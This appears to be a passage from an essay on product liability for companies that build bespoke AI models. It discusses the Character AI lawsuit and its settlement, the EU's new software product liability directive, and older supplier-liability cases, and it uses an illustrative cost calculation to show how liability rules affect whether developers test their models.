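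Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that the decision could make any company liable for products that others build with its model, which would push model makers to offer only their own apps. The legal test is narrower, because a company that supplies a sound general model and takes no part in the integration meets neither condition for liability. But the worry is reasonable if a court is willing to count cloud computing as a large part of the integration.

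Goldman also criticises the judge's decision to treat the app as a product. She did so only for defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not for the ideas and expressions in it. He considers this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction could also produce strange results for a hospital's model. Failing to refuse a request looks like a design defect, while giving a wrong dose is arguably just information, even though the wrong dose may be more likely to kill someone.

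According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied that it had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. Before a trial could test that denial, the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms were undisclosed and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling therefore helps predict which claims can get past the first stage, but it doesn't show what a supplier would have to pay for.

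### Software under the new European directive

The European Union's new product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, according to a summary by the European Parliament. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A patient harmed by a hospital's defective model could have a claim, while a customer who loses savings by following a bank model's advice would need another legal basis. The directive also depends on national laws to take effect, and Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

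The definition of a manufacturer quoted by DataGuidance covers a company that develops a product, has one designed or manufactured, or develops one for its own use. In a bespoke project, both the developer and the client could meet it. Several companies can be liable for the same damage, so an injured patient may be able to bring a claim without first working out whether the developer's training or the hospital's instructions caused the error.

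DataGuidance explains that if a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the result as newly supplied. A developer that tunes a model for a hospital in 2027 might therefore come under the new rules, even if it released the starting model years earlier. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer's tuned version can keep the starting model's later deadline. There is a good case for treating a fine-tune that makes a hospital's model answer many more dangerous questions as a substantial modification, however little computing power it used.

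According to Januschewsky, manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software. This is reasonable, because only a company with control can make the repair. But the rule also gives a developer a reason to hand over the weights and give up control, even if it could run the model more safely than the client. A bespoke contract should therefore settle who will supply security updates after the handover.

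The directive leaves many claims to national negligence law. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove a company's fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers disagreed in October about whether to revive such rules.

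### Whether knowledge should increase a developer's duties

A common argument for stricter duties is that a bespoke developer knows what its client will do with the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly did with the Pentagon. The court cases give this argument only limited support:

| Case | What the supplier knew | Who made the risky choice | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boyle* | That the Marines would fly the helicopter | The government, if it approved the hatch design | Defence available if it disclosed known dangers |
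| *Lewis* | That the oil was for Lewis's new machinery | Mobil | Liable |
| *Zaza* | That the buyer was to add safety devices | Maxwell House | Not liable |
| *Michalko* | That the owner probably wouldn't add safety devices | The owner, but the rebuilder could have corrected it | Could be strictly liable |
| *Garcia* | Dangers of an earlier model, according to Garcia | Google and Character Technologies together, according to Garcia | Claim continued, then settled |

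A supplier's control over the risky choice explains the results better than its knowledge of the buyer's purpose. The suppliers most exposed to liability had made that choice or could have corrected it. Knowing the purpose didn't make a supplier liable by itself, since Sikorsky knew it was building a military helicopter and could still have a defence. Reliance matters because it shows which side was supposed to make the choice. Lewis relied on Mobil to choose the oil, while Maxwell House designed its own system and hired experts to install it.

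Once a supplier has some control, its knowledge matters because it helps the supplier decide what to warn about and makes doing nothing harder to excuse, as in *Michalko*. A developer's control over the training of a bespoke model is a good reason to make it retest the model. What the developer knows about the client's work should then determine what the tests cover, such as drug doses for a hospital or fraud for a bank.

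A buyer can also rely on the developer for only part of a model's behavior. If a hospital relies on the developer for refusals but on its own toxicologists for doses, the contract can assign tests of refusals and tests of doses to different people.

If liability depends on what a developer knows, the developer might avoid finding out about dangers. The third condition in *Boyle* covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. It stops a supplier from profiting by hiding a test result, but a supplier that never runs the test has nothing to disclose. Claims for aiding and abetting have the same weakness, since they require actual knowledge.

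Some invented figures show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose tuning has a probability q of creating a serious fault that a test would find. The test costs c and repairing the fault costs r. If nobody repairs the fault, there is a probability h that it leads to a successful claim for an amount L. The expected costs are

Testing: c + qr

Not testing, if the developer is liable for unknown faults: qhL

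Let c be $13,000, roughly the earlier estimate for a hospital's set of drug-dose questions. Let q be 10 percent, r $50,000, h 5 percent and L $5 million. Testing then costs the developer

$13,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $18,000

and not testing costs

0.1 × 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $25,000

A developer that is liable whether or not it knew about a fault saves $7,000 by testing. If it is liable only for faults it knew about, it saves $18,000 by not testing, even though the patients face the same danger under both rules.

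The *Lewis* ruling offers a better approach, because Mobil had to get the information it needed. A similar rule for AI could treat a developer as knowing whatever a standard retest would have revealed, along with the answers to a few basic questions about the model's users, purpose and location. The Supreme Court rejected the stricter rule in *Boyle* partly because it would put a contractor at risk "unless it identifies all design defects". A fixed set of tests and questions would avoid that problem, because the developer wouldn't be liable for a fault it couldn't reasonably have found.

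Some clients will refuse to answer, especially if the work is classified. The developer should then record the refusal and state which uses it has tested, and the client should take responsibility for any other uses. A developer that writes "general office use" in the contract while its engineers help connect the model to a weapons system shouldn't get this protection.

Strict liability also removes the advantage of not asking, since the developer pays whether or not it knew. It can still fail if injured people rarely bring successful claims. In the example, testing is worthwhile for the developer only if h is above

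$18,000 / (0.1 × $5,000,000) = 3.6%

If only 3 percent of serious faults led to a successful claim, skipping the test would cost the developer $15,000, less than the test itself. Such low rates are plausible for bespoke models, because a patient may never learn that a model suggested the dose, and a bombing victim's family is unlikely to see a classified prompt. A direct legal duty to test would still apply, because it doesn't depend on anyone winning a lawsuit.
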